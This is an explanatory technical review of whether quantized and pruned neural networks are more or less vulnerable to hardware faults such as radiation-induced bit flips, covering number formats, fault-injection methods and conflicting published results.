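# Quantization, pruning and hardware faults: whether compressed neural networks are more or less vulnerable, and what that does to their power savings

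## How quantization, pruning and hardware faults work

Quantization and pruning shrink a trained neural network so it needs less memory and power. Quantization stores the network's numbers in fewer bits, and pruning removes some of the numbers. Engineers use both to fit networks into cars, satellites and battery-powered sensors, where hardware errors sometimes occur, such as a stored 0 turning into a 1 or a wire sticking at one value. Published results conflict on whether compression makes a network more or less sensitive to these errors. If a compressed network needs heavy protection against them, that protection could use up part of the power that compression saves.

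The devices that most need compression often have the most faults and the least capacity for protection against them. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) describes small devices that face radiation, temperature swings and reduced supply voltage, but lack the energy and silicon for the error correction used in servers. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, 2024) notes that duplicating an accelerator (a chip, or part of one, built to run neural networks) and comparing the two outputs doubles the area required. Satellites can carry radiation-hardened chips, but these are expensive, slower and several manufacturing generations old, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Companies are therefore adapting commercial designs. Google has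 tested one of its accelerators in a proton beam, and on 1 December 2026 Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin platform redesigned for space with SpaceX, according to *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026).

### Weights and multiply-accumulate operations

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a stored number, the weight, and adds up the products. Training sets the weights. Inference is the later use of the finished network on new inputs. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, one output is:

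y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An activation function then adjusts y. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The result, called an activation, becomes an input to the next layer.

Hardware builds the sum one product at a time and keeps the running total in a register called the accumulator. With weights 0.5 and −0.25 and inputs 4 and 2, the accumulator goes from 0 to 2 and then to 1.5. Each step is one multiply-accumulate operation, or MAC. An accelerator has an array of units that perform MACs in parallel. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) describes each unit as a multiplier and an adder with small buffers for inputs, weights and partial sums. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea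 and Echanobe, 2024) tests a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. This network has 31.14 million parameters and performs 34.6 billion operations per image.

### Number formats

Developers usually train networks in floating point, which works like scientific notation. The 32-bit version, FP32, has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. If s is the sign bit, e the exponent and m the mantissa, the value is:

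v = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

The number 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its sign bit is 0, its exponent field holds 126 and its mantissa encodes the .5. The exponent sets the size of the number and the mantissa gives its digits, so a flipped exponent bit can make a small weight enormous. The 16-bit version, FP16, has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, and subtracts 15 from the exponent field instead of 127.

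Quantized networks mostly use integers. INT8 covers the whole numbers from −128 to 127, and INT4 covers −8 to 7. Binary networks use one bit per weight, where a stored 0 means −1 and a stored 1 means +1.

| Format | Bits per weight | Largest range | Size compared with FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | about ±3.4 × 10³⁸ | same |
| FP16 | 16 | about ±65,500 | 2 times smaller |
| INT8 | 8 | −128 to 127 | 4 times smaller |
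| INT4 | 4 | −8 to 7 | 8 times smaller |
| Binary | 1 | −1 or +1 | 32 times smaller |

Besides shrinking a network, quantization can let it use integer arithmetic units. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) note in *The Weight of a Bit* that these are generally faster and more energy-efficient than floating-point units.

Real weights are mostly fractions, so an integer format needs a rule for turning integers back into fractions. The usual rule is:

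ŵ = S(w − Z)

Here w is the stored integer, S is the scale, Z is the zero-point and ŵ is the weight the network effectively uses. If S = 0.01 and Z = 10, the software stores a weight of 0.753 by dividing it by S to get 75.3, rounding to 75, adding Z and saving 85. Reading it back gives 0.01 × (85 − 10) = 0.75, so the rounding error is 0.003. With these settings INT8 spans −1.38 to 1.17. INT4 has only 16 levels, so it needs S = 0.17 to cover the same span, and the rounding error can reach 0.085.

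A layer's weights usually share one scale and one zero-point. Using more pairs per layer improves accuracy but takes more storage, and Bacellar and colleagues point out that a separate pair for every weight could nearly triple it. A bit flip in a shared scale or zero-point alters every weight in the layer, while a flip in a stored integer alters only one. If flips land at random, they rarely hit the shared numbers. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights, an 8-bit zero-point and a 32-bit scale, the shared numbers take up 40 of 8,000,040 bits, or about five in a million.

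An "INT8 network" is rarely 8-bit throughout. The standard conversion in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on small devices, turns weights and activations into 8-bit numbers but leaves biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums) at 32 bits, because errors in them do more harm. Accumulators must be wider than 8 bits, since the product of two 8-bit numbers can fill 16. Many accelerators and older studies use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed place for the binary point, such as a 16-bit number with three integer bits and 13 fractional bits.

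### Two kinds of pruning

Unstructured pruning zeroes the individual weights that seem to matter least. The layer keeps its shape but has zeros scattered through it. Structured pruning deletes whole filters or channels, the groups of weights that together produce one output map, leaving a smaller layer without scattered zeros.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues note that unstructured pruning can usually remove more weights before accuracy suffers, but it is useful only on hardware that handles sparse matrices well. A simple accelerator works through the weights in a fixed order. It still fetches and multiplies by each zero, which takes as many clock cycles as any other weight. To skip the zeros, the chip needs extra circuitry, plus memory to record where the remaining weights belong. Structured pruning avoids this problem because it leaves a smaller dense layer, which any accelerator can run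 faster.

Structured pruning removed 99% of the parameters and 75% of the operations from their road-scene network, cutting its size from 118.77 MB to 1.24 MB. Conversion to INT8 then reduced the size to 0.31 MB. The global overlap between predicted and true regions fell only slightly, from 94.67% to 94.39%. Quantization alone would have reduced the unpruned network to 29.70 MB and made each operation less demanding, but the network would still have needed all 34.6 billion operations.

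### Kinds of fault and where they strike

Soft errors corrupt data without damaging the hardware, so writing the correct value again fixes them. They occur when a particle deposits charge in a circuit and flips a stored bit, or causes a brief voltage pulse that a nearby register captures as data. At ground level, the particles are mainly neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chip. In orbit, protons and heavier cosmic rays matter more.

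In a stuck-at fault, a manufacturing defect or ageing permanently fixes a cell or wire at 0 or 1. The fault has no effect while the correct value matches the stuck one, so a cell stuck at 0 does harm only when it should hold a 1.

Timing errors appear when the supply voltage is too low, because transistors switch more slowly and a result may arrive after the clock has triggered the register to capture it. Manufacturers leave a guardband, a margin between the rated voltage and the lowest voltage at which no errors appear. Memory has a related weakness, because small manufacturing differences leave some cells less stable than others. *Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) classes faults in these weak cells as static because they persist in the same place, unlike faults caused by a particle strike.

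Attackers can also cause faults on purpose. Some methods, such as electromagnetic pulses or lasers, need physical access to the device. Attackers don't need physical access to exploit Rowhammer, a weakness of DRAM (a computer's main memory) in which repeated access to some cells disturbs their neighbours. Natural faults occur at random, but a capable attacker may be able to choose a bit where a fault does the most damage.

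How long a fault lasts and how much it affects depend on where it occurs. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every inference until the weight is reloaded, while one in an activation is gone when the next input arrives. A transient error in an accumulator corrupts one sum, but a stuck bit can corrupt any sum computed there. Faults in control circuits can also cause wrong answers, even though those circuits hold no part of the network. In Arm's Ethos-U55, an accelerator for embedded devices, Tyagi and colleagues found that soft errors in the units that direct data and decode weights generally led to more wrong answers than errors elsewhere.

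Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user defines after manufacture by loading a configuration, are also vulnerable to faults in that configuration. Most FPGAs store it in ordinary memory cells, where a flipped bit can change the circuit and cause errors until the configuration is reloaded. Not every configuration bit matters to a given design. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a small image classifier on an AMD FPGA, the design software marked 13.2 million of 30.9 million configuration bits as essential.

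### Measuring faults and failures

Most faults have no visible effect. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) sort the outcomes into crashes, masked faults, which leave the output unchanged, and silent data corruption (SDC), in which the program finishes normally with a wrong output. They call an SDC tolerable if it changes the network's scores but not its decision, and critical if it changes the decision. Li and colleagues count an image classifier's output as an SDC only when its top-ranked class differs from that of a fault-free run. Because SDC rates depend on how a study defines SDC, two studies can report different rates for the same behaviour.

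The bit error rate (BER) is the probability that a stored bit is wrong. A million INT8 weights occupy eight million bits, so a BER of one in a million means eight wrong bits on average. Researchers often raise the BER step by step until accuracy starts to fall. Reagen and colleagues found that networks with weights in 16-bit fixed point reached this point at BERs ranging from 4 × 10⁻⁹ for a large image classifier to 6 × 10⁻⁶ for a small one.

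Calculations with BER usually assume that bits flip independently. Bacellar and colleagues, whose theory relies on this assumption, say it suits isolated memory errors but not stuck cells, failed memory lines or bursts that hit several neighbouring bits. These correlated faults can distort a whole layer more often than the independent model predicts.

The SDC rate is the share of trials, counted as either faults or inferences, that end in silent corruption. Li and colleagues compiled a table from several studies in which one injected fault had a 0.0025 chance, or one in 400, of reaching the output of an INT8 version of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, counted per inference instead. Their proton test of Google's accelerator gave about one SDC per 17 rad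 (a unit of radiation dose), and they expect 150 rad a year in orbit behind thick shielding. That is about nine SDCs a year, or roughly one in three million inferences at one inference per second. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first is the chance of corruption once a fault has happened, while the second also accounts for how rarely faults happen.

The FIT rate (failures in time) counts failures per billion hours of operation. ASIL-D, the strictest car safety level, allows fewer than 10 FIT for the whole chip, and an accelerator gets only a share of that. If a million cars with chips at exactly 10 FIT each drove for an hour a day, the fleet would average one failure every 100 days. AMD's *Reliability Estimation*, a guide for FPGA designers, explains that a fleet of 1,000 units has 1,000 times the FIT of one unit, but each unit's own risk stays the same. Google's nine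 SDCs a year equal about a million FIT. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider that rate probably acceptable for inference in orbit, though it far exceeds the ASIL-D limit.

### Testing a network against faults

Simulated fault injection is the cheapest method. In its simplest form, a program flips bits in the stored weights, runs the network and checks the answers. The researcher has full control over the number and position of the faults and can easily compare two formats under identical conditions. Reagen and colleagues checked their simulator against a real chip by lowering the voltage of the chip's weight memory and measuring both the BER and the classification error. On average, the simulated error was within 12% of the measured error. This was a favourable case, however, because the network had only three layers, classified handwritten digits and had faults only in its weight memory.

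No one can test every bit of a large network under every condition, so researchers sample. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues used a standard formula for the number of injections n:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults in a layer, e is the margin of error, t reflects the confidence level and p is the expected failure rate. The study used a 2.5% margin, 95% confidence (t = 1.96) and the cautious assumption p = 0.5. With these values, the required sample levels off near 1,540 faults for large layers, and the study injected 1,550 per layer, 155,000 in all. That is enough to find sensitive layers but too few to measure rare failures well. If one fault in 400 caused an error, 1,550 injections would produce about four errors, too few to distinguish two formats with modestly different error rates.

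Flipping weights in software also misses faults in the processor. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) compared weight injection with a method that alters a program's instructions to imitate stuck-at faults inside a graphics processor (GPU). Weight injection never caused a crash, while faults in the GPU's registers caused crashes in up to 47.5% of trials for one network. Critical SDCs reached 31% with register faults, against at most 10% with weight injection. The ranking of three software protections also differed between the two methods. Some of this gap exists because weights and registers are different targets, but that is a reason for caution about any study that draws conclusions about a whole device from corrupting only weights.

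More detailed simulations model the chip's circuits, but they take a lot of computing time. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) tests a circuit that helps a particle-physics experiment decide which collisions to record. Testing its 211,245 signals one fault at a time would have taken about 488 days even with parallel runs, so the researchers injected several faults per run, at a rate far above the natural rate. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents an accelerator for satellites, uses one fault per run but with smaller layers and a random sample of 100,000 faults per scenario. Between 6.5% and 7.6% of the faults in the unprotected version gave a wrong result.

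Researchers can also cause faults in real hardware by lowering a chip's voltage, corrupting an FPGA's configuration or, as Breier and colleagues did, applying electromagnetic pulses to a memory chip that holds the network's weights. The faults then follow the device's actual pattern, including several wrong bits at once. These tests can also expose failures that weight simulation cannot reproduce, such as a processor jumping to the wrong instruction, an example given in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026). However, researchers cannot control exactly which bits change, and the results are specific to one chip and one way of disturbing it. The same paper warns that fault rates from FPGAs do not apply directly to packaged commercial accelerators.

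Radiation-beam tests come closest to natural conditions because particles can strike every exposed part of the device, including parts that no simulator represents. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues put GPUs in beams of about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. The natural rate at sea level is about 13 per hour, so the beam was nearly a billion times as intense, and the tests were equivalent to more than 380,000 years of normal operation. To convert the result to FIT, researchers divide the number of errors by the total neutrons per square centimetre, which gives the device's sensitivity, then multiply by the natural rate to get errors per hour. At sea level, 100 errors after 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre would mean 13 errors per billion hours, or 13 FIT.

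Their tests also showed that simulating only single bit flips can underestimate errors. For YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images, the beam caused missed or false detections at 8.66 times the simulated rate. One particle can upset circuitry that 32 parallel threads share and corrupt all of them at once. When the researchers simulated that kind of damage, the rate came close to the beam's.

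A beam test rarely shows where a fault began. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) studies an 8-bit accelerator in simulation because few signals inside a physical chip can be observed. Memon and colleagues had this problem when they exposed an FPGA running a 16-bit fixed-point classifier to protons. They recorded seven interruptions and two silent corruptions. In the longer corruption, the network answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten test images contained a bird. The answers arrived on schedule, and the system log, memory test and power readings looked normal. All nine events began while a wide beam covered the processor, its memory chip and part of the board, and none began under a narrower beam aimed at the processor. This pattern points to the memory chip as the source, but the wide-beam runs came later, after the board had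 already absorbed radiation, so the team could not identify the faulty part. With nine events and no known source, a test like this can establish that silent failures happen on a real device, but not how much the number format contributed to them.

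## The case that lower precision makes networks more resilient

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes the common view that quantization makes networks more resilient to random bit flips, because one flip can change a low-precision number only by a limited amount. According to Bacellar and colleagues, engineers once expected FP32 to be the most robust format because of its wide range and redundant digits. That wide range is now seen as a weakness, because flipping an exponent bit can change a weight greatly, while an integer stays within its narrow range whichever bit flips.

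### The same weight in three formats

In FP32, a weight of 0.05 is stored as 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so the exponent field holds 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the leading 0 adds 128 to the field, and the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹²³, or about 1.7 × 10³⁷. In FP16, the exponent field for the same weight holds 10, or 01010 in binary. Flipping its leading 0 multiplies the weight by 65,536, to about 3,277.

For INT8, suppose the layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, with a scale of 1/256 and a zero-point of 0. The software stores 0.05 as 13, which reads back as 0.051. The top bit of an INT8 number is worth −128, so flipping it turns 13 into −115, which reads back as −0.45. This moves the weight by 0.5, the most any single flip can.

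| Format | Bit flipped | 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | sign | −0.05 |
| FP32 | top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| FP32 | second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| FP32 | lowest exponent bit | 0.1 |
| FP32 | top mantissa bit | 0.034 |
| FP16 | top exponent bit | 3,277 |
| INT8 | top bit | −0.45 |
| INT8 | second bit | 0.30 |
| INT8 | lowest bit | 0.047 |

Only one of the 32 bits in the FP32 weight causes a catastrophic error when flipped. Among the other 31, the worst flip raises the weight to 0.8, and most exponent flips shrink it towards zero, which has about the same effect as deleting it. But trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, and every weight in that range has a 0 in its top exponent bit. Flipping that bit to 1 can make the weight enormous, so nearly every weight in an FP32 network is vulnerable to a single flip.

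If the input is 2, the corrupted FP32 weight contributes 3.4 × 10³⁷ to the sum, and rounding discards all the other terms, whereas the worst INT8 flip changes the same sum by 1. After another layer or two, the FP32 values may exceed the largest number the format can hold and become infinite.

### Expected error under random flips

Some researchers attribute the resilience of quantized networks to training, which they think finds "flat" solutions, where small changes in the weights barely affect the output. Bacellar and colleagues object that a flat solution on one dataset is weak evidence about other datasets. They instead calculate how much error each number format produces regardless of the training data, assuming that each bit flips independently with probability p, the bit error rate (BER).

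Their measure is the expected squared error of one neuron's sum, the average of (y′ − y)², where y is the correct sum and y′ the corrupted one. For floating-point weights it is:

E[(y′ − y)²] = Σ xᵢ²(Ωᵢ − Γᵢ²) + (Σ xᵢ(Γᵢ − wᵢ))²

Here Γᵢ is the average value of weight i after random flips and Ωᵢ is the average of its square. The first term measures how much the corrupted sum varies, and the second how far its average is from the correct value. Exponent flips dominate both. For the weight of 0.05, even a BER of one in a billion makes Ω about 3 × 10⁶⁵, because the rare flip to 1.7 × 10³⁷ contributes its square to the average. In the worst case, Ω grows as 2 to the power 2ᴱ, where E is the number of exponent bits. The calculation leaves out flips that produce infinities or invalid numbers, which would make the average meaningless.

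A binary weight has no exponent and no high-order bits. A flip turns +1 into −1 or the reverse, so the error is always 2, and the formula becomes:

E[(y′ − y)²] = 4p(1 − p)Σxᵢ² + 4p²y²

With 100 inputs of +1 or −1, a BER of one in a thousand and a correct sum of 20, this comes to about 0.4, so a typical error is about 0.6. Flipping the sign of a weight is a bigger change than flipping the lowest bit of an INT8 weight, as Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge. The advantage of the binary format is that a bit flip can't do anything worse to a weight than change its sign.

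Ordinary integers come next in their ranking, with an error limited by the format's range. Affine-quantized integers, which have a scale and zero-point, rank third, ahead of floating point, which ranks last. If the scale and zero-point are intact, the affine error is the integer error multiplied by S². A flip in the scale can do more damage than one in the zero-point, because the scale is usually a floating-point number, and a flip in its top exponent bit can make it enormous. But each layer has only one such bit. At a BER of 10⁻⁵, a layer with a million FP32 weights would have about ten flipped top exponent bits on average, while its quantized version would have a one in 100,000 chance of a flip in the top exponent bit of its scale.

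Average squared error is an unreliable guide to accuracy, though. A classifier that is already guessing gets no worse when a weight goes from 10⁴ to 10³⁷, but the squared error grows by a factor of 10⁶⁶. By this measure, FP16 should be vastly safer than FP32, but in Bacellar and colleagues' experiments the two formats failed at about the same BER. This is presumably because a weight of 3,277 is already large enough to determine the output when the other weights are fractions.

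### Why the activation function matters

Whether a huge sum reaches the next layer depends on the activation function. ReLU turns a large negative error into zero, which limits the damage to the loss of one neuron's output, but passes on a large positive error in full. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output stays between 0 and 1, caps the error at 1. A step function, which outputs 0 or 1 according to the sign of its input, removes the error unless the sign changes. Bacellar and colleagues therefore rank step functions as the most resilient and ReLU as the least. When they varied only the activation function in an FP32 network, ReLU failed at the lowest BER and the step-like functions at the highest.

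Bounded activations matter more as networks get deeper. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by λ² and adds an amount ν of its own. After L layers, the total is:

ν(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾)

Six layers produce a total squared error of 63ν if each layer doubles the error, but the total stays below 2ν at any depth if each layer halves it. This is only a rough model because real layers don't all behave alike, but when the team tested networks of one to six layers, accuracy fell faster in the deeper ones.

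Binary networks usually have both one-bit weights and step-like activations, and each protects them separately. INT8 networks get a weaker form of the protection from activations, because an 8-bit activation cannot exceed the top of its range, however large the sum it is computed from.

### Tests on small networks

Bacellar and colleagues tested the ranking on tasks from MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite for very small devices. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits, clothing and spoken keywords, and detecting faulty machines by sound. The basic network had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons. They compared seven formats (FP32, FP16, FP8, INT8, INT4, INT2 and binary), with about 100 random trials at each bit error rate.

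FP32 and FP16 networks fell to random guessing at a BER of around 10⁻⁵, while binary networks stayed usable up to about 10⁻³, a hundred times higher. The worked example helps explain why the floating-point networks failed at that rate. The digit classifier has about 203,500 weights, or 6.5 million bits in FP32. A BER of 10⁻⁵ flips about 65 bits, and on average two of those are top exponent bits. At 10⁻³, about 200 of the binary version's weights have the wrong sign, but that is only one in a thousand, and no single weight can outweigh the rest.

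The integer networks in these tests used one scale and zero-point per layer. Plain integers rank as more resilient in the theory, but the team left them out because they were not accurate enough even without faults. The binary networks also lost some accuracy. On spoken keywords, FP32 was slightly more accurate than binary until errors appeared. FP32 could still be the better choice for a device whose memory almost never fails, even though it is more fragile.

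The team also tested a more extreme design that replaces weights with small lookup tables. Each table takes a few binary inputs and returns a stored 0 or 1. A table with six inputs has 64 entries, so flipping one entry changes the output for only one of the 64 possible input patterns. These networks lost about 2% of their accuracy with 10% of their bits flipped, and 8% with 20% flipped. Conventional floating-point networks for the same tasks had already fallen to chance accuracy with 1% of their bits flipped, and binary networks failed at slightly higher error rates. Bacellar and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace large image or language networks.

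All of these results come from simulated, independent bit flips in stored parameters. Bacellar and colleagues expect the ranking to hold for correlated faults as long as each fault stays local and bounded, but they leave testing this to future work. A failed memory line may not meet that condition if it corrupts hundreds of neighbouring weights, or corrupts a layer's scale along with them.

### Comparisons inside a single network

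Two separately trained networks can differ in more than their number format. A partly quantized network allows a closer comparison because it contains both low-precision and high-precision parameters.

Binary image classifiers often keep floating-point numbers in their first and last layers and in the normalization steps that rescale values between layers. In *ZOBNN*, Ghavami, Shahidzadeh and colleagues (2024) simulated memory faults in such a network and in a fully floating-point version. The floating-point network began to lose accuracy at a fault rate of 10⁻⁶ and did no better than chance at 10⁻⁴. The binary network was almost unaffected at 10⁻⁵ and had lost about half its accuracy at 10⁻⁴.

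When Ghavami and colleagues corrupted one layer at a time, the binary convolutional layers were the least sensitive, even though they took up the most memory and so received the most bit flips. The floating-point parts failed at lower fault rates, but their format might not be the reason, since a normalization parameter rescales a whole channel and could be critical in any format. The team then converted those parameters to integers with a limited range, which improved accuracy at a fault rate of 10⁻⁴ by up to 32.32% in one binary design and 24.81% in another. The parameters still did the same thing, so the gain must come largely from how the network stored them.

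ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, shows a similar contrast after a single bit flip. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* reports that one random flip in a high-precision group of parameters lowers the quantized network's accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip in a quantized group lowers it by a median of zero. Part of this gap may come from the parameters' roles rather than their precision, because the high-precision groups in such classifiers hold values such as biases, each of which affects a whole output channel. The result still supports the view that quantized weights tolerate random flips well, but it also means that a network described as INT8 can be much more fragile than its INT8 weights.

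### What the large published ratios measure

*Evaluating Fault Resiliency of Compressed Deep Neural Networks* (Sabbagh, Gongye and colleagues, 2019) reported that binary quantization made two image classifiers 10,000 times more resilient in simulation. One was LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, and the other was the much larger VGG16. The abstract gives this ratio without defining it. It might compare the fault rates that the networks tolerate, or the chances that a given fault changes an answer, and a large gain in one does not imply an equal gain in the other. If the ratio compares tolerated fault rates, it is a hundred times larger than the gap between floating-point and binary networks in the MLPerf Tiny tests. The figure is best treated as a result for those two networks under one fault model.

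*Reliability Evaluation of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2020) reports that integer quantization made networks up to 27.4 times more resilient than FP32, and up to 108.7 times when combined with pruning. Goldstein's doctoral thesis, *Resilient and Secure Deep Learning-Oriented Microarchitectures* (2022), explains the method. The experiments flipped single random bits in the weights of AlexNet, ResNet18 and ResNet50, three image classifiers of increasing depth. They used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and counted how often the top-ranked class changed. Each result is an average over five rounds.

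The figure of 27.4 therefore compares how often one flip changes the answer in FP32 and in INT16. It measures sensitivity per fault, so it is not affected by the integer network having fewer bits. Quantization had little effect on accuracy here. ResNet50 scored 76.13% in both FP32 and INT16, and 75.75% in INT8.

Goldstein also recorded which bit positions caused the wrong answers. In FP32, most came from the top exponent bit, consistent with the worked example. A random flip hits that bit only about 3% of the time, so the great majority of single flips were harmless even in FP32. In INT16, the sign bit did the most damage, followed by the other high-order bits, but the integer range limited how large the damaged weights could get.

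The figure of 108.7 compares an unpruned FP32 network with one that is both quantized and about 85% pruned, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of lower precision. It also doesn't measure the drop in risk from one fault, because the pruning part of the gain depends on an assumption that the smaller network is exposed to fewer faults.

### A larger network and its accuracy cost

In *Self-Supervised Pretraining and Quantization for Fault Tolerant Neural Networks*, Milazzo, Fosson and colleagues (2025) tested 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on satellite photographs. The quantized networks stayed close to their fault-free accuracy up to a fault rate of 10⁻⁴. On ImageNet, the standard version lost 13.66 percentage points of accuracy at the highest rate tested. Milazzo and colleagues attribute the resilience to the limited range of 8-bit activations, which clips extreme values much as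 a bounded activation function does.

Having fewer bits to corrupt cannot explain a result this large. ResNet-50 has about 25.5 million parameters, so a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴ means roughly 20,000 wrong bits in the 8-bit version. With only about 245 wrong bits (a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷), the unquantized network classified just 1.9% of ImageNet images correctly, even with a safeguard that zeroed unusually large activations.

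The comparison still makes quantization look better than it should, because the team injected the unquantized faults into a 32-bit fixed-point format, with 15 integer bits and 16 fractional bits, instead of floating-point numbers. Each integer bit is worth between 1 and 16,384, so nearly half the bits in a small weight can make it far too large, whereas only one bit can in FP32. The experiment shows that a tight range protects a network better than a very loose one, but it does not directly measure the benefit of replacing FP32 with INT8.

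Quantization also reduced accuracy much more here than in Goldstein's tests. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, the unquantized network was about 99% accurate without faults, while the 8-bit version was 25.52% accurate. The quantized network kept nearly all of that accuracy as the fault rate rose, but it had little left to lose because it was already close to guessing. The loss from quantization depended on how the network was trained. On ImageNet, quantization lowered accuracy by 3.18 points after one method of pretraining on unlabelled images, and by 1.21 points after a variant that accounted for the rounding error.

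### Range and width

Integers are safer than floating point only when their range fits the weights. In *Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability depending on their Data Representation*, Ruospo, Bosio and colleagues (2020) injected permanent faults into the weights of LeNet-5, one at a time. They called a fault unsafe if it changed the top-ranked class or moved that class's score by more than 5%. In FP32, every unsafe fault was in an exponent bit. Yet the unsafe rate was about ten times as high in 32-bit fixed point with 15 integer bits, the format that Milazzo and colleagues later used as their baseline. All the network's weights lay between −0.6 and 0.6, so the integer bits did nothing except make large errors possible.

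With a single integer bit, the 18-bit and 10-bit fixed-point versions had about a tenth of the unsafe rate of FP32. Ruospo and colleagues point to a similar result from Reagen and colleagues, who found an 8-bit fixed-point format ten times more fault-tolerant than a 16-bit one with an extra integer bit. The narrower format also had the smaller range, so that comparison cannot separate the effects of range and width.

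Most of the evidence for lower precision is limited because it compares floating point with integers, or a loose range with a tight one, and seldom compares wide and narrow integers that cover the same range. Bacellar and colleagues tested INT8, INT4 and INT2, and report that resilience rose as precision fell. But they compared the formats at equal BER, where an INT4 network has half as many flipped bits as an INT8 network of the same shape. Goldstein compared the effect of single flips and found that INT8 networks gave wrong answers up to 22.5 times as often as INT16 ones. In Ruospo and colleagues' tests, the 18-bit, 10-bit and 6-bit formats all had one integer bit, so they covered almost the same range. In the first layer, the unsafe rate roughly doubled from 18 bits to 10, then tripled from 10 bits to 6.

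## The case that lower precision makes networks more vulnerable

In an integer format, one bit flip can move a weight by at most half the format's range, and flips in narrower formats come close to that limit more often. In tests by Goldstein and by Ruospo and colleagues, integer formats with fewer bits did worse per flip. Quantized networks also depend on a few shared numbers, and 8-bit hardware has parts much wider than 8 bits.

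### Larger steps and smaller margins

Suppose again that a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5. INT8 divides this range into 256 levels, and its bits are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 levels. A flip at a random position moves the weight by about 32 levels on average, or 0.125. INT4 has only 16 levels, with bits worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the average flip moves the weight by 0.234. For a format with B bits and a range R, the average change is:

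R(1 − 2⁻ᴮ) / B

| Format | Average change from one flip | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| INT16 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| INT8 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| INT4 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| INT2 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

The largest change from a single bit flip is the same in every row, but the average change rises as precision falls because narrower formats lack the low-order bits, where a flip does almost nothing. Flipping any of the four lowest bits of an INT8 weight changes it by about 0.03 or less, while flipping even the lowest bit of an INT4 weight changes it by 0.06.

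Some experiments fit this pattern. Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025), in *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices*, describe simulations in which Taheri and colleagues flipped single bits in the activations of two image classifiers. The loss of reliability was negligible at 8 bits and about 10% at 4 bits. *A Survey on Impact of Transient Faults on BNN Inference Accelerators* (2020) tested networks that used one-bit and two-bit numbers with up to 100 injected faults, and concluded that storing fewer bits made the accelerator more vulnerable.

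These tests compare formats at equal numbers of faults. At an equal BER, going from INT8 to INT4 halves the number of flips but roughly doubles the size of each. The integer formula from Bacellar and colleagues gives an expected squared error per weight of about pR²/3 for both formats, where p is the BER, so by that measure the two effects almost exactly cancel.

Memory layout raises the same problem. In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) ran three small satellite-image classifiers on a microcontroller that reads memory in 8-bit bytes. A 4-bit weight can either share a byte with another weight or take up a whole byte, with four bits of padding. The team flipped random bits in one layer until an answer changed, then reloaded the weights and repeated the test. Packed layers failed after fewer flips because they had no padding to absorb them. But the unpacked layout takes up twice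 as much memory, so the same radiation would cause twice as many flips. Half of those would land in the padding, so the weights would be hit equally often in both layouts.

Coarse quantization may also leave a network with less margin for error. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a fault changes the answer only if it closes the gap between the top score and another one. Rounding can shrink that gap even when the answer stays correct. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* shows how much the gap can matter by comparing two versions of LeNet, a small image classifier. One classified digits with 98.6% accuracy, and the other classified colour photographs with 70.8% accuracy. Faults in the most sensitive register changed up to about 2.5% of answers in the first and 30% in the second. The KU Leuven team attributes the difference mainly to the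 second network's lower accuracy.

But both versions used 8 bits, so the comparison doesn't show that quantization caused the smaller margin. Quantization often reduces accuracy only slightly. In Guimarães and colleagues' tests, going from 8 bits to 4 lowered it by less than one percentage point.

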